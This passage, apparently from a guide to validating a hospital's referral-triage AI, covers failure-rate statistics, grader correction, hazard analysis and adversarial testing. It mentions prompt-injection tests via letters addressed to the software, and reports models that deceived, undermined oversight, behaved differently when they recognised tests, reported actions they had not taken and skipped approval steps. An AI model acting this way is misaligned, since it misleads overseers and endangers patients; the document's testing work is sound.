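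*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, reports three figures that separate these patterns: the share of cases a system gets right on every attempt, the share it gets right at least once, and the share on which it gives the same verdict every time. Subtracting the first from the third gives the share on which it repeats the same wrong verdict every time. NIST found a contrast of this kind between two tasks on which a group of language models averaged about 83 per cent. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent on each question when judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their results varied less from question to question.

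Repeated runs also make an estimate more precise, but only up to a limit. Miller divided the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers, and repeats reduce only the second. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, running each question twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. If an assistant always fails on the same letters, running 100 letters ten times each gives no more precision than running them once. Miller also warned against lowering the model's randomness setting just to get steadier scores. The result would then apply to a system operating under different conditions from the one the hospital will use.

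### Wrong answer keys

Measuring a failure rate requires correct answers, and the experts who supply them can make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best system they tested, had answered several physics problems incorrectly. When they rechecked the problems and consulted the experts who had set them, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions all matched Astra's answers, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also found two prompts that did not specify a convention, and they changed the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had chosen.

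Reviewing only the apparent failures can inflate a score, because it restores marks the system lost to errors in the key but doesn't remove marks it gained by matching those errors. The inflation is probably small in the physics test, where most answers were numbers that a system would hardly match by accident. With only two labels, urgent and routine, the assistant and the key can easily make the same mistake. The validator should therefore also ask clinicians to recheck a random sample of the cases where the assistant and the key agree, without telling them the assistant's answers.

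Small errors in the key matter most when the tolerance is strict. If 15 of 3,000 letters labelled urgent were really routine, a perfect assistant would appear to miss 1 urgent letter in 200, which is five times what the board allows. The opposite error is harder to spot, because an urgent letter that staff labelled routine never gets into the urgent set. The test therefore leaves out some of the letters that people find hardest. The hospital could recover some of these by looking for patients diagnosed with cancer within a few months of a referral that staff had labelled routine.

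### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Summaries have no simple answer key, and clinicians' time is expensive, which is why the validator used a model to grade them. Suppose clinicians have checked this grader on other summaries. It flags 80 per cent of the defective ones (its sensitivity) and passes 98 per cent of the sound ones (its specificity). If the true defect rate is π, the share it flags should be

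0.80π + 0.02(1 − π)

Setting this equal to 0.04 gives π = 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6 per cent, which is about 26 defective summaries in the 1,000. The grader correctly flags about 21 of them and wrongly flags about 19 sound summaries, so nearly half of its 40 flags are wrong.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as graders. Without the correction, this grader's results overstate defect rates below about 9 per cent and understate higher ones.

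The flagged share has a standard error of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 513), or about 0.87 percentage points. Dividing by 0.78 gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the corrected rate, and a 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors either side) of roughly 0.4 to 4.7 per cent. The one-sided upper bound is about 4.4 per cent. The test therefore does not establish whether the assistant is within the 3 per cent tolerance. A validator who had trusted the grader and treated all 1,000 summaries as independent would have reported 4 per cent, with an interval of 2.8 to 5.2.

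Even the wider interval is too narrow, because it treats the grader's error rates as exact. If the clinicians estimated those rates from 50 defective and 250 sound summaries, a formula from Lee and colleagues that adds this uncertainty gives an interval from zero to nearly 6 per cent. Almost all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, the share of sound summaries that the grader passes. The corrected defect rate is 3.8 per cent if the true specificity is 99 per cent, but 1.3 per cent if it is 97 per cent.

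Even with an unlimited number of graded summaries, the interval would still run from about 0.4 to 4.8 per cent, because the validator would know no more about the grader. Checking the grader on more sound summaries would be better. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find out which kind of error contributes more uncertainty, and here the best split would be about 13 sound summaries for each defective one. It may be simpler to have clinicians read the 40 flagged summaries, which removes the false alarms, and then a random sample of the other 960 to look for defects the grader missed.

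These problems are worse with a weak grader. The 0.78 in the calculation is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and for a grader that does little better than guessing, that quantity is close to zero. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable. A grader that flags nothing reports a failure rate of zero whatever the true rate is, which leaves nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people have also checked some cases.

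The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same from one batch to another. The checked set may contain a much larger share of defective summaries than the test does, but the defects must be equally hard to spot in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its correction, which applied error rates from 164 checked pairs to 65,704 pairs that a model had classified. A new version of the hospital's assistant may leave out subtler facts than the old one did, so someone should measure the grader's sensitivity again after each update.

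### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95 per cent interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation that works well with thousands of cases. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated smaller tests, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. With 100 cases, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time.

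This shortfall can be much larger when failures are rare. Suppose a clinician reads 100 summaries and finds one defect. The upper end of the usual interval is 2.95 per cent, just inside the tolerance. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend and common statistical software includes, runs from 0.2 to 5.4 per cent. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely has the same upper end. An assistant with a defect rate of exactly 3 per cent has a 19 per cent chance of producing no more than one defect in 100 summaries, and the usual interval would fall within the tolerance whenever that happened. If the clinician finds no defects, the usual interval shrinks to a single point at zero, while the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3 per cent.

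Miller recommended the normal approximation and Bowyer and colleagues argue against it, but they mostly discuss tests of different sizes. The choice matters less for the 1,000 summaries. Using a Wilson interval for the flagged share moves the corrected range from 0.4–4.7 per cent to about 0.8–5.2 per cent, which is no more useful to the board.

Reliable intervals are harder to calculate when cases are clustered. In small clustered tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals; ordinary and cluster-adjusted standard errors did not. Qiu found that another common method, resampling whole clusters from the test data, is also unreliable when there are few clusters. Its intervals contained the true score 85 per cent of the time with ten maths templates and 53 per cent of the time with two code repositories. Widening the ordinary interval by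 a correlation taken from earlier results brought the figure for single-attempt scores back to between 93 and 98 per cent. Fifty clinics is a reasonable number, but a validator who visits only three should not expect to learn from the sample how much clinics differ.

### Comparing two versions

When the supplier offers an update, the validator should run both versions on the same letters. Some letters are hard for any version, and comparing results letter by letter cancels out much of that shared difficulty. Miller points out that this makes the comparison more precise without extra questions.

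Suppose clinicians grade both versions' summaries of the same 1,000 independently drawn letters, and find 40 defective summaries from the old version and 28 from the new one. If the validator treats these as separate samples, the improvement of 1.2 percentage points has an interval of about −0.4 to 2.8, so it could be chance. But suppose both versions failed on 24 letters, only the old one failed on 16, and only the new one failed on 4. The 24 shared failures don't help show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of the other 20 letters, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen only about 1.2 per cent of the time. Accounting for this pairing narrows the interval for the improvement to about 0.3 to 2.1 points.

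This is McNemar's test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to a stricter outcome, whether an agent completes a task on every run. A hospital that cares about consistency could do the same. Whichever outcome is used, the validator should decide beforehand on the smallest improvement worth detecting. In one of Miller's examples, a test needed about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

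The new version is better, but its defect rate may still exceed the tolerance, because 28 defects in 1,000 give a Wilson interval of about 1.9 to 4.0 per cent, which still extends past it. The 4 letters that only the new version got wrong are also worth reading carefully, because an update that removes many small omissions might have introduced a more dangerous one.

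## Designing tests that search for failure

A random sample can easily miss all the letters that cause the worst mistakes. If one kind of letter makes up 1 in 10,000 urgent referrals, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 26 per cent chance of including it. The assistant could therefore pass the test even if it fails on every letter of that kind. For this reason, validators also use adversarial tests, which are chosen to be likely to make the system fail. They work out how a patient could come to harm, list the conditions that could lead to it, search those conditions for failures within a fixed budget, and trace each failure to its cause. However, the share of adversarial tests that the assistant fails does not estimate its failure rate in normal use, because the tester picked the letters for their difficulty.

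### From the claim to hazards

Testers can start with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an established method described in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018). It begins with losses, which are outcomes the people involved won't accept, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For the claim about misfiled letters, the hazard is an urgent referral waiting in the routine queue. Whether the wait harms the patient depends on how fast the illness progresses, which the hospital can't control.

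Leveson and Thomas advise describing hazards at the level of the whole system, without naming causes, and keeping the list to about seven to ten. "The model misreads tables" is a cause, and a validator who starts there may overlook other causes, such as letters that arrive with a page missing. Each hazard can be restated as a constraint, such as "no urgent referral waits in the routine queue." A further constraint covers what must happen if the first is violated, for example that someone finds the letter before the delay does harm. The validator can test this too, by placing a few invented urgent letters in the routine queue and seeing whether the hospital's weekly check finds them.

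The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The assistant labels letters, the booking software acts on the labels, and staff learn about mistakes from clinics and complaints. For each action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it were done wrongly, not done, done at the wrong time or done for the wrong length of time, and then why that might happen. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that crashed because vibration from its unfolding legs produced a false touchdown signal, and its computer shut off the thrusters while it was still in the air. Testing the language model alone would not reveal that the hospital's assistant could correctly mark a letter routine on the text it received while the page with the alarming blood result was still in the scanner.

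Researchers have only recently applied STPA to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the danger that a model outgrows its safeguards. It derives a constraint that the system must detect such a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. STPA takes a lot of expert time, so *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses language models to do some of the work. It also applies STPA to its own tool and identifies new hazards, including unlogged model calls and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. If the supplier wrote the description, the validator should check it against the real system before a model uses it.

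### Conditions, tests and pass rules

Next, the validator lists the conditions that could cause each hazard. An urgent referral could end up in the routine queue because the warning sign is in a table, because the doctor asked for a routine appointment out of habit, or because an update changed how the assistant reads abbreviations. Clinicians, booking staff and old complaints are probably better sources for this list than the supplier's documentation, which mostly covers conditions the supplier has thought of.

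| Hazard | Test family | Example input | Pass rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An urgent referral waits in the routine queue | Boundary cases | Two letters that differ only in a blood result, one just below the hospital's cut-off for urgency and one just above | The letter above the cut-off is urgent on every run |
| An urgent referral waits in the routine queue | Combinations of conditions | The only warning sign is in a table, and the doctor asks for a routine appointment | Urgent on every run |
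| An urgent referral waits in the routine queue | Metamorphic tests | An urgent letter with a different surname and the paragraphs in another order | The label stays urgent |
| A specialist relies on a summary that omits an important fact | Metamorphic tests | A letter before and after the validator adds a penicillin allergy | The second summary includes the allergy |
| A referral is in no queue | Boundary cases | A very long fax, a blank page, one scan containing two patients' letters | Every patient has a place in a queue or a nurse has the letter |
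| Text in a letter controls the assistant | Human or automated red team | A letter containing a passage addressed to the software | The same label as without the passage |
| A patient loses an appointment (booking version only) | Whole sequences of actions | Two patients share a name, and the booking system fails halfway through | The other patient's appointment never changes, and a nurse gets an alert |

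The validator has to write the pass rules before seeing any output, for the same reason that the definition of a defective summary has to come before the sampled test.

### Boundary cases and combinations

Software often fails at the boundaries of its rules. If the hospital treats a symptom as urgent from the age of 50, the validator tests the system on patients aged 49 and 50, and on one who turns 50 between the date on the letter and the day it arrives. These tests take little effort and have clear answers, but they find faults only at boundaries that somebody knows about.

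Other failures occur only when two or more conditions are present together. The assistant might handle a warning sign in a table, and a doctor's request for a routine appointment, but fail when a letter has both. Ten yes-or-no conditions like these make 1,024 combinations, and clinicians would have to write a letter for each. But six carefully chosen letters can cover every combination of settings for any two conditions, and twelve can do so for any three. So few are enough because each letter has a setting for all ten conditions and therefore tests 45 pairs at once.

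Covering a pair of conditions doesn't guarantee finding the failure. If the assistant fails only one time in five on a letter that combines them, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing the problem, so the validator should run each letter several times. A bigger limitation is that combining the ten listed conditions won't reveal a fault that depends on a condition outside the list.

### Changes that should not matter

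Many letters have no agreed correct label. The validator can still change something irrelevant, such as the patient's surname, and check that the system's label stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh brought the idea to a wide audience in language processing with CheckList in 2020. It combined simple cases with known answers, invariance tests, in which changing the input should not change the output, and directional tests, in which changing the input should move the output in a known direction. In their user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The systems tested did narrow jobs, such as judging whether a review was positive, but the same kinds of test are easy to apply to a summariser.

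A clinician has to decide which changes are irrelevant. A surname never affects urgency, but a patient's age or sex might. Labels can also change at random, so if 2 per cent flip when unchanged letters are rerun, a 2 per cent flip rate after changing the surname is no evidence that the surname matters. Passing an invariance test doesn't show that the labels are accurate, because an assistant that marks every letter routine would pass every such test.

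### Searching with an optimiser

A program can also search for failures by itself. It makes small changes to a letter, scores how close the assistant came to failing, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats. The score might be the share of 20 runs in which the assistant marked an urgent letter as routine.

Left to itself, such a program tends to produce absurd cases. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many settings some failure is almost always reachable, since an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane too late for you to react. They therefore search for the *likeliest* path to failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the objective as choosing actions a₀, …, aₜ to

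maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here the actions are disturbances such as gusts of wind or another driver's moves, the s terms are the successive states of the simulation, E is the set of failures, and P is the probability of the whole sequence.

Most sequences never reach E, so the program needs a measure of how close each one comes. The Stanford AI Lab describes one method, which minimises c(X) − λp(X). The cost c falls as the sequence X gets closer to failure, p is the sequence's probability, and λ sets how much weight that probability gets.

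Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues solved the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work best. One version doesn't need access to the internals of the system or the simulator, only control over the simulator's random numbers. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions, to find the most likely ways for two or three simulated aircraft to come dangerously close, and gave the results to the development team. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The method found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

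Suppose a search finds two letters that the assistant misfiles. In the first, the warning sign is in a table (5 per cent of urgent letters) and the doctor asks for a routine appointment (10 per cent). The second combines a handwritten warning (1 per cent), a sideways scan (2 per cent) and a rare language (0.1 per cent). If these features are independent, about 1 urgent letter in 200 has the first combination and 1 in 5 million has the second. An ordinary search might report either letter, but adaptive stress testing would favour the first because it is more likely to occur.

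P is hard to find for letters. The hospital would have to count how often each feature occurs, and multiplying these frequencies gives the wrong answer if, say, the same clinics send both handwritten and sideways letters. The probability that a language model assigns to a text can't be used instead, because it measures how predictable the wording is rather than how often doctors send such letters. The most likely failure can also be a small part of the total risk if there are thousands of less likely ones.

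These methods were first developed for software-controlled machines such as cars and aircraft. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews them for that field. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook published in November, combines techniques from several fields in one mathematical framework and includes healthcare and finance among the intended uses.

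### Human red teams

A red team is a group of people or programs whose job is to make a system fail or misbehave. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team starts from possible harms and works backwards to how someone could cause them, much as STPA does. Its members play both attackers and ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. Accidental failures probably matter more for this hospital, since few family doctors want to fool the assistant.

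They found that simple, handmade methods often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks. They also recommend testing the whole product, because a weakness in the model may be harmless in the finished product, and other weaknesses lie in the software around the model. One model they tested usually refused harmful requests when they were typed but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. A validator who tested the referral assistant only on typed letters could miss a similar weakness in how it handles scans.

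Human testers have knowledge that a search program lacks. A cancer nurse, for example, can write a letter in which three mild symptoms together suggest a serious illness. But Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to keep probing whatever area quickly yielded harmful outputs, and could leave harder areas untested. Expert teams had more freedom, and in two cases the work lasted six or seven months.

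The instructions given to testers also affect which failures they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) varied only the instructions given to automated red teams, and both the attacks and the harms they uncovered changed. A team told to "find unsafe outputs" might spend its week getting the assistant to write offensive text. "Find an urgent patient who would end up waiting" is a better instruction for this hospital, though a few testers should work without it in case the hazard analysis missed something.

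### Auditing by other models

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates much of this work. A tester writes a short scenario, and an *auditor* model acts it out with the target model over many turns, playing the user and simulating any tools the target tries to use. A *judge* model then scores the transcript. The first release tested 14 models on 111 scenarios and found cases where models deceived, tried to undermine oversight or helped with misuse. Human testers could have set up the same situations, but much more slowly.

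Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number of scenarios to 181. Two auditor models ran every scenario on each target, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per target. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, and a hospital can't check them against a tolerance. Anthropic explains that their absolute size depends on how many scenarios give the target an opportunity to misbehave, and that this number is largely arbitrary.

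Models can also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed target models pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 10 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it 2 per cent of the time. Having the auditor revise each message, using criticism from a copy of the target, raised those figures to 26 and 7 per cent.

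Realism also changed which failures appeared. Sonnet 4.6 refused some harmful requests when the auditor made them bluntly but complied when similar harm was part of routine work. When Ahlqvist and colleagues instead used about the same amount of computing for longer audits with several branches, they found worse behaviour but less realistic conversations. They prefer the longer audits for finding as much bad behaviour as possible, and the realistic ones when there is reason to think the model is behaving well only because it has noticed the test.

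Making a test more realistic can also make its scores misleading. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models then overlooked them. Such a model gets a good score without having faced the choice of whether to misbehave. The validator should therefore check in the transcript that the target reached the situation being tested.

In May 2026 Anthropic released a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. An add-on called Dish runs the test inside the software and instructions that surround the model in real use. For the referral assistant, the equivalent is to send invented letters through the hospital's scanner and booking system. An auditor model could write thousands of these letters, but clinicians should read some of them, because testing with a letter that no doctor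 would write provides little evidence.

### Agents and whole sequences of actions

Suppose the supplier offers a version of the assistant that also books appointments. This version is an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. It might find the patient's record, choose a clinic, cancel an old slot, book a new one and write to the patient. Each step can work on its own and the sequence can still fail, for example if the booking system goes down after the cancellation. With five possible events at each of ten steps, there are nearly 10 million sequences, so testers can't try them all. Adaptive stress testing suits this problem because it was designed to search sequences.

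The pass rule has to cover what the agent did as well as what it reported. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their audits more realistic, the audits also became longer, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken and skipped approval steps. A validator who read only the agent's closing message, "appointment booked", would pass such a run. It is better to compare the booking system before and after the run, and also to check each step, because an agent could cancel a stranger's appointment and restore it an hour later without changing the final state.

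Short tests can miss problems. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 on differently filtered data and audited each with Petri. In audits of up to 30 turns, one kind of filtering reduced worrying behaviour compared with no filtering. In audits of 10 turns, the filtered model scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that short conversations seldom put a model under enough pressure, but they didn't test that explanation.

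Simulated tools can mislead as well. *ANCHOR* (2026) audited agents that took real actions on a live computer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the auditor's requests and scored 82.1 for harm and risk, compared with 13.0 under Petri, where the auditor simulates the tools. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor model made almost no difference. The gap may come from the live setting, the special training ANCHOR's auditor had received, or both. Either way, a low score from one audit tool is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

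### Budget, stopping rule and log

The validator should set the number of runs and days for each hazard before the search begins. Otherwise the team will probably spend most of its time on whichever hazard produces failures quickly, as the crowdworkers did. Fixing these limits also makes methods comparable. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gave an automated search a set number of queries and measured how fast it found distinct failures, how many threat categories it reached, how severe and novel the failures were, how often they recurred on another attempt, and how many were false alarms.

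The simplest stopping rule is to stop when the budget runs out. A more informative rule is based on how ecologists estimate the number of species they haven't yet seen. If n tests have exposed f causes of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test will expose a new cause is roughly f/n. If 2,000 test letters have exposed 14 causes, 6 of them only once, that chance is about 0.3 per cent, so the next 1,000 letters might reveal up to three more causes. The validator could agree to extend the search if the chance is still above 0.1 per cent when the budget runs out.

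This estimate, which statisticians call Good–Turing, assumes that the next tests come from the same source as the earlier ones. A search that uses earlier failures to choose new tests breaks that assumption, so the validator should apply the formula to a batch drawn at random from the possible tests. Even then, it estimates the tester's chance of finding a new fault, while the hospital cares about a patient's chance of encountering one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) addresses how likely a user is to encounter an undiscovered defect.

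These tests are useful only if testers log every attempt, including those that found no failure, because three failures in 50 attempts suggest a much less reliable system than three in 50,000. Each log entry should include the input, the output, the software version and settings, the method, and the tester's instructions.

### From a failure to a repair

When a letter fails, the validator first reruns it to see how often it fails, then cuts it down to find which part causes the failure. The usual method is to split the letter in half, keep whichever half still fails, and repeat. If a single line in a 40-line letter causes the failure, about six rounds will isolate it.

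Randomness makes this slower. Suppose the letter fails in one run out of five. The validator deletes a paragraph, runs the shorter letter three times and sees no failure. That would happen about half the time even if the paragraph had no effect on the failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures by luck falls below 5 per cent only after 14 runs.

The validator then groups failures by cause. Sixty misfiled letters might have only four causes, and the supplier needs to know what those are. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that a few recurring patterns account for most failures of language models in any one field, and that the number of known patterns grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed. If so, going from 100 observed failures to 1,000 would reveal about as many new patterns as going from 10 to 100. The paper treats this as a postulate because nobody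 has yet measured the relationship directly. A validator could measure it by recording how many distinct causes the team knew of after each batch of failures.

After the supplier repairs a fault, the validator reruns the letters that failed and then tests fresh ones with the same cause. Suppose the assistant used to miss 1 in 50 of the letters whose only warning sign is in a table. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is now lower, the validator would need to test 149 fresh letters of this kind without a miss. About 50 arrive each month, so collecting enough real ones would take three months, and the validator will probably have to write some. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming, which here would mean telling the supplier the cause of a failure but withholding most of the letters that show it.

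The repair may also have broken something else. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues adapted their method to check for this. The adapted version runs two systems side by side and searches for the most likely case in which one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older collision-warning system it was to replace. A hospital could search the same way for letters that only the new version misfiles, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample.

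### How much one search misses

Recent studies suggest that a single search misses many failures. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), researchers used language models to look for security flaws in software, running each of 24 configurations twice. On average, one run found 68 to 91 per cent of what the same model found in both runs combined. Across all the models, the two rounds found 265 distinct confirmed causes, 38 of which came from one model alone. The best model found 160, or 60 per cent, but its true coverage is lower because the 265 exclude any that every model missed.

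An AI attacker that succeeds less often may try a wider variety of attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 automated attacks on one deliberately weak system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in fully in 85 per cent of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56 per cent but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. A validator might therefore use the more varied model to look for weaknesses and the more reliable one to confirm them. Neither model is recent, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the trade-off is worth checking for in newer models.

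The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many causes of failure both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 causes of misfiled letters, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it seems to find about 60 per cent of all causes. If its 12 are 60 per cent of the total, there are about 20. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about 4. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all causes are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Two teams that use the same auditor model and the same instructions may agree almost completely and still miss many causes.

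The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because results depend on the testing team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. Researchers have tested auditors' skill more directly by planting faults and checking whether the auditors find them.

### Whether red teaming is theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and governments have used "red teaming" as a catch-all answer to worries about AI, to the point that it verges on security theatre. They examined six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. Goals ranged from a specific national security risk to anything "harmful". Organisers published examples of their findings for only half the exercises. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and outsiders often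 couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which partly justifies its use. Feffer and colleagues want red teams to continue alongside other tests, with recorded answers to a list of questions about the version tested, the harm sought, the team, its resources and who will fix what it finds. They relied on public information, so they may not have seen everything the companies did.

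Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in reply to such scepticism. They describe each finding using a fixed form that records the system, the person whose role the tester played, the method, the weakness and the harm. This answers the complaint that the work has no structure, at least at Microsoft. The form doesn't show how much the team missed, and Microsoft has an interest in the reputation of its testing. Its red team identifies risks but leaves the fixes to product teams, so a reader would still need to know whether the fixes worked.

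*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that today's exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models. Red teaming began in the military as a way to challenge a whole plan. At the hospital, a team with that wider scope would ask whether nurses have stopped glancing at letters marked routine now that software sorts them.

Teams often summarise their work as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that made the system fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions how people compare these rates. The rates depend on which attempts the team chose to make, so estimating how often the system will fail in use requires further information.

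Critics can most easily dismiss testing as theatre when no result could have changed the decision. The hospital's board can address this by writing down, before the search starts, which findings would stop the launch. For example, it could decide to stop the launch if any ordinary letter repeatedly leaves an urgent patient out of every queue.

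## From failures found by search to failures expected in use

Suppose the validator's search finds a weakness in letters that family doctors dictated in a second language. The validator tests 200 urgent letters of this kind, and the assistant marks 60 of them routine, an attack success rate of 30 per cent. This would be the hospital's miss rate only if every urgent referral were dictated in a second language. If the validator had added 800 urgent letters that the assistant marks correctly, the same weakness would have produced a rate of 6 per cent.

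The rate also depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the security-testing company Gray Swan, includes a contest from November 2026 in which 4,508 people tried to get past the safeguards of AI models. Of the 5.7 million messages they sent, 2.8 per cent succeeded, but 26 per cent of the people succeeded at least once. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary user will get a harmful answer.

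### Weighting each group by its share of referrals

The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the rates in each group of letters:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is a group's share of urgent referrals, taken from the operational profile, and each p is that group's miss rate. The groups must not overlap, and together they must cover every urgent letter.

Letters dictated in a second language are 0.2 per cent of urgent referrals, so they add 0.002 × 0.30 = 0.0006, or 0.6 misses per 1,000 urgent referrals, which is about 7 patients a year. Suppose the validator also draws 3,000 of the other urgent letters at random and finds no misses.

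| Group | Share of urgent referrals | Test result | Estimated misses per 1,000 urgent referrals | Upper bound per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictated in a second language | 0.2% | 60 misses in 200 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| All other letters | 99.8% | 0 misses in 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The best estimate is within the board's tolerance of 1 in 1,000, but the upper bound is well above it. Adding two 95 per cent bounds is a little crude. Each can be too low 5 per cent of the time, so both are guaranteed to hold only about 90 per cent of the time. But both rates are unlikely to be near their limits at once. A Bayesian calculation that combines the two groups, and assumes beforehand that every rate is equally likely, gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per 1,000, which is still too high.

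The hospital can fix this with little extra work by sending every letter in the group to staff. Only two urgent letters a month fall in the group, but the hospital has to divert all of the group's letters because it doesn't yet know which are urgent. If the group makes up the same share of routine referrals, that means 40 letters a month out of 20,000. The assistant's bound then falls to about 1 in 1,000, just within the tolerance, though any letters that staff misfile would count separately. The hospital also needs a way to recognise these letters, such as a tick box on the referral form. If doctors forgot to tick it half the time, the bound would rise again to about 1.4 in 1,000.

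Both numbers behind the 0.6 need checking. If the 0.2 per cent came from finding 6 such letters in a sample of 3,000, the true share could be nearly 0.4 per cent, and this group's bound alone would be 1.4 per 1,000. Checking a year's 12,000 urgent referrals would give a tighter upper limit. If 24 of them were in the group, the share could be at most about 0.3 per cent.

The 30 per cent is also less certain than it looks. At two a month, 200 real letters would take more than eight years to arrive, so people probably wrote most of the test letters specifically for the test. If the validator included the letters that first exposed the weakness, or wrote more like them, the rate is probably too high. After a search identifies a group, the validator should set aside the letters that the search found and measure the rate on new ones. The validator could, for example, pick ordinary urgent letters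 at random and ask doctors who work in a second language to dictate them again.

### Importance sampling

Weighting by group treats all the letters in a group as equally likely to be tested. *Importance sampling* gives each test its own weight. Let p(x) be the probability that letter x arrives in normal use and q(x) the probability that the validator's method picks it. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

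(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 if the assistant fails on the letter and 0 if it passes. If the validator picks a letter 50 times as often as it would arrive, a failure on it counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

In the example, second-language letters are 6.25 per cent of the 3,200 tests but 0.2 per cent of urgent referrals, so each letter has a weight of 0.2 / 6.25, or 0.032. With 60 misses on these letters, the estimate is 60 × 0.032 / 3,200, or 0.6 per 1,000, as before. The other letters each have a weight of about 1.06, so one miss among them would raise the estimate about as much as 33 misses on second-language letters.

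The method can go badly wrong when the search neglects a common kind of letter. Suppose one kind makes up 1 per cent of urgent referrals but only 0.01 per cent of the tests, so that each test of that kind gets a weight of 100. A batch of 3,200 tests has a 73 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the estimate omits that kind. If one does appear and fails, that single failure adds 31 misses per 1,000 to the estimate. These errors would cancel out over many repeats of the whole batch, which is why statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but the hospital will commission only one batch.

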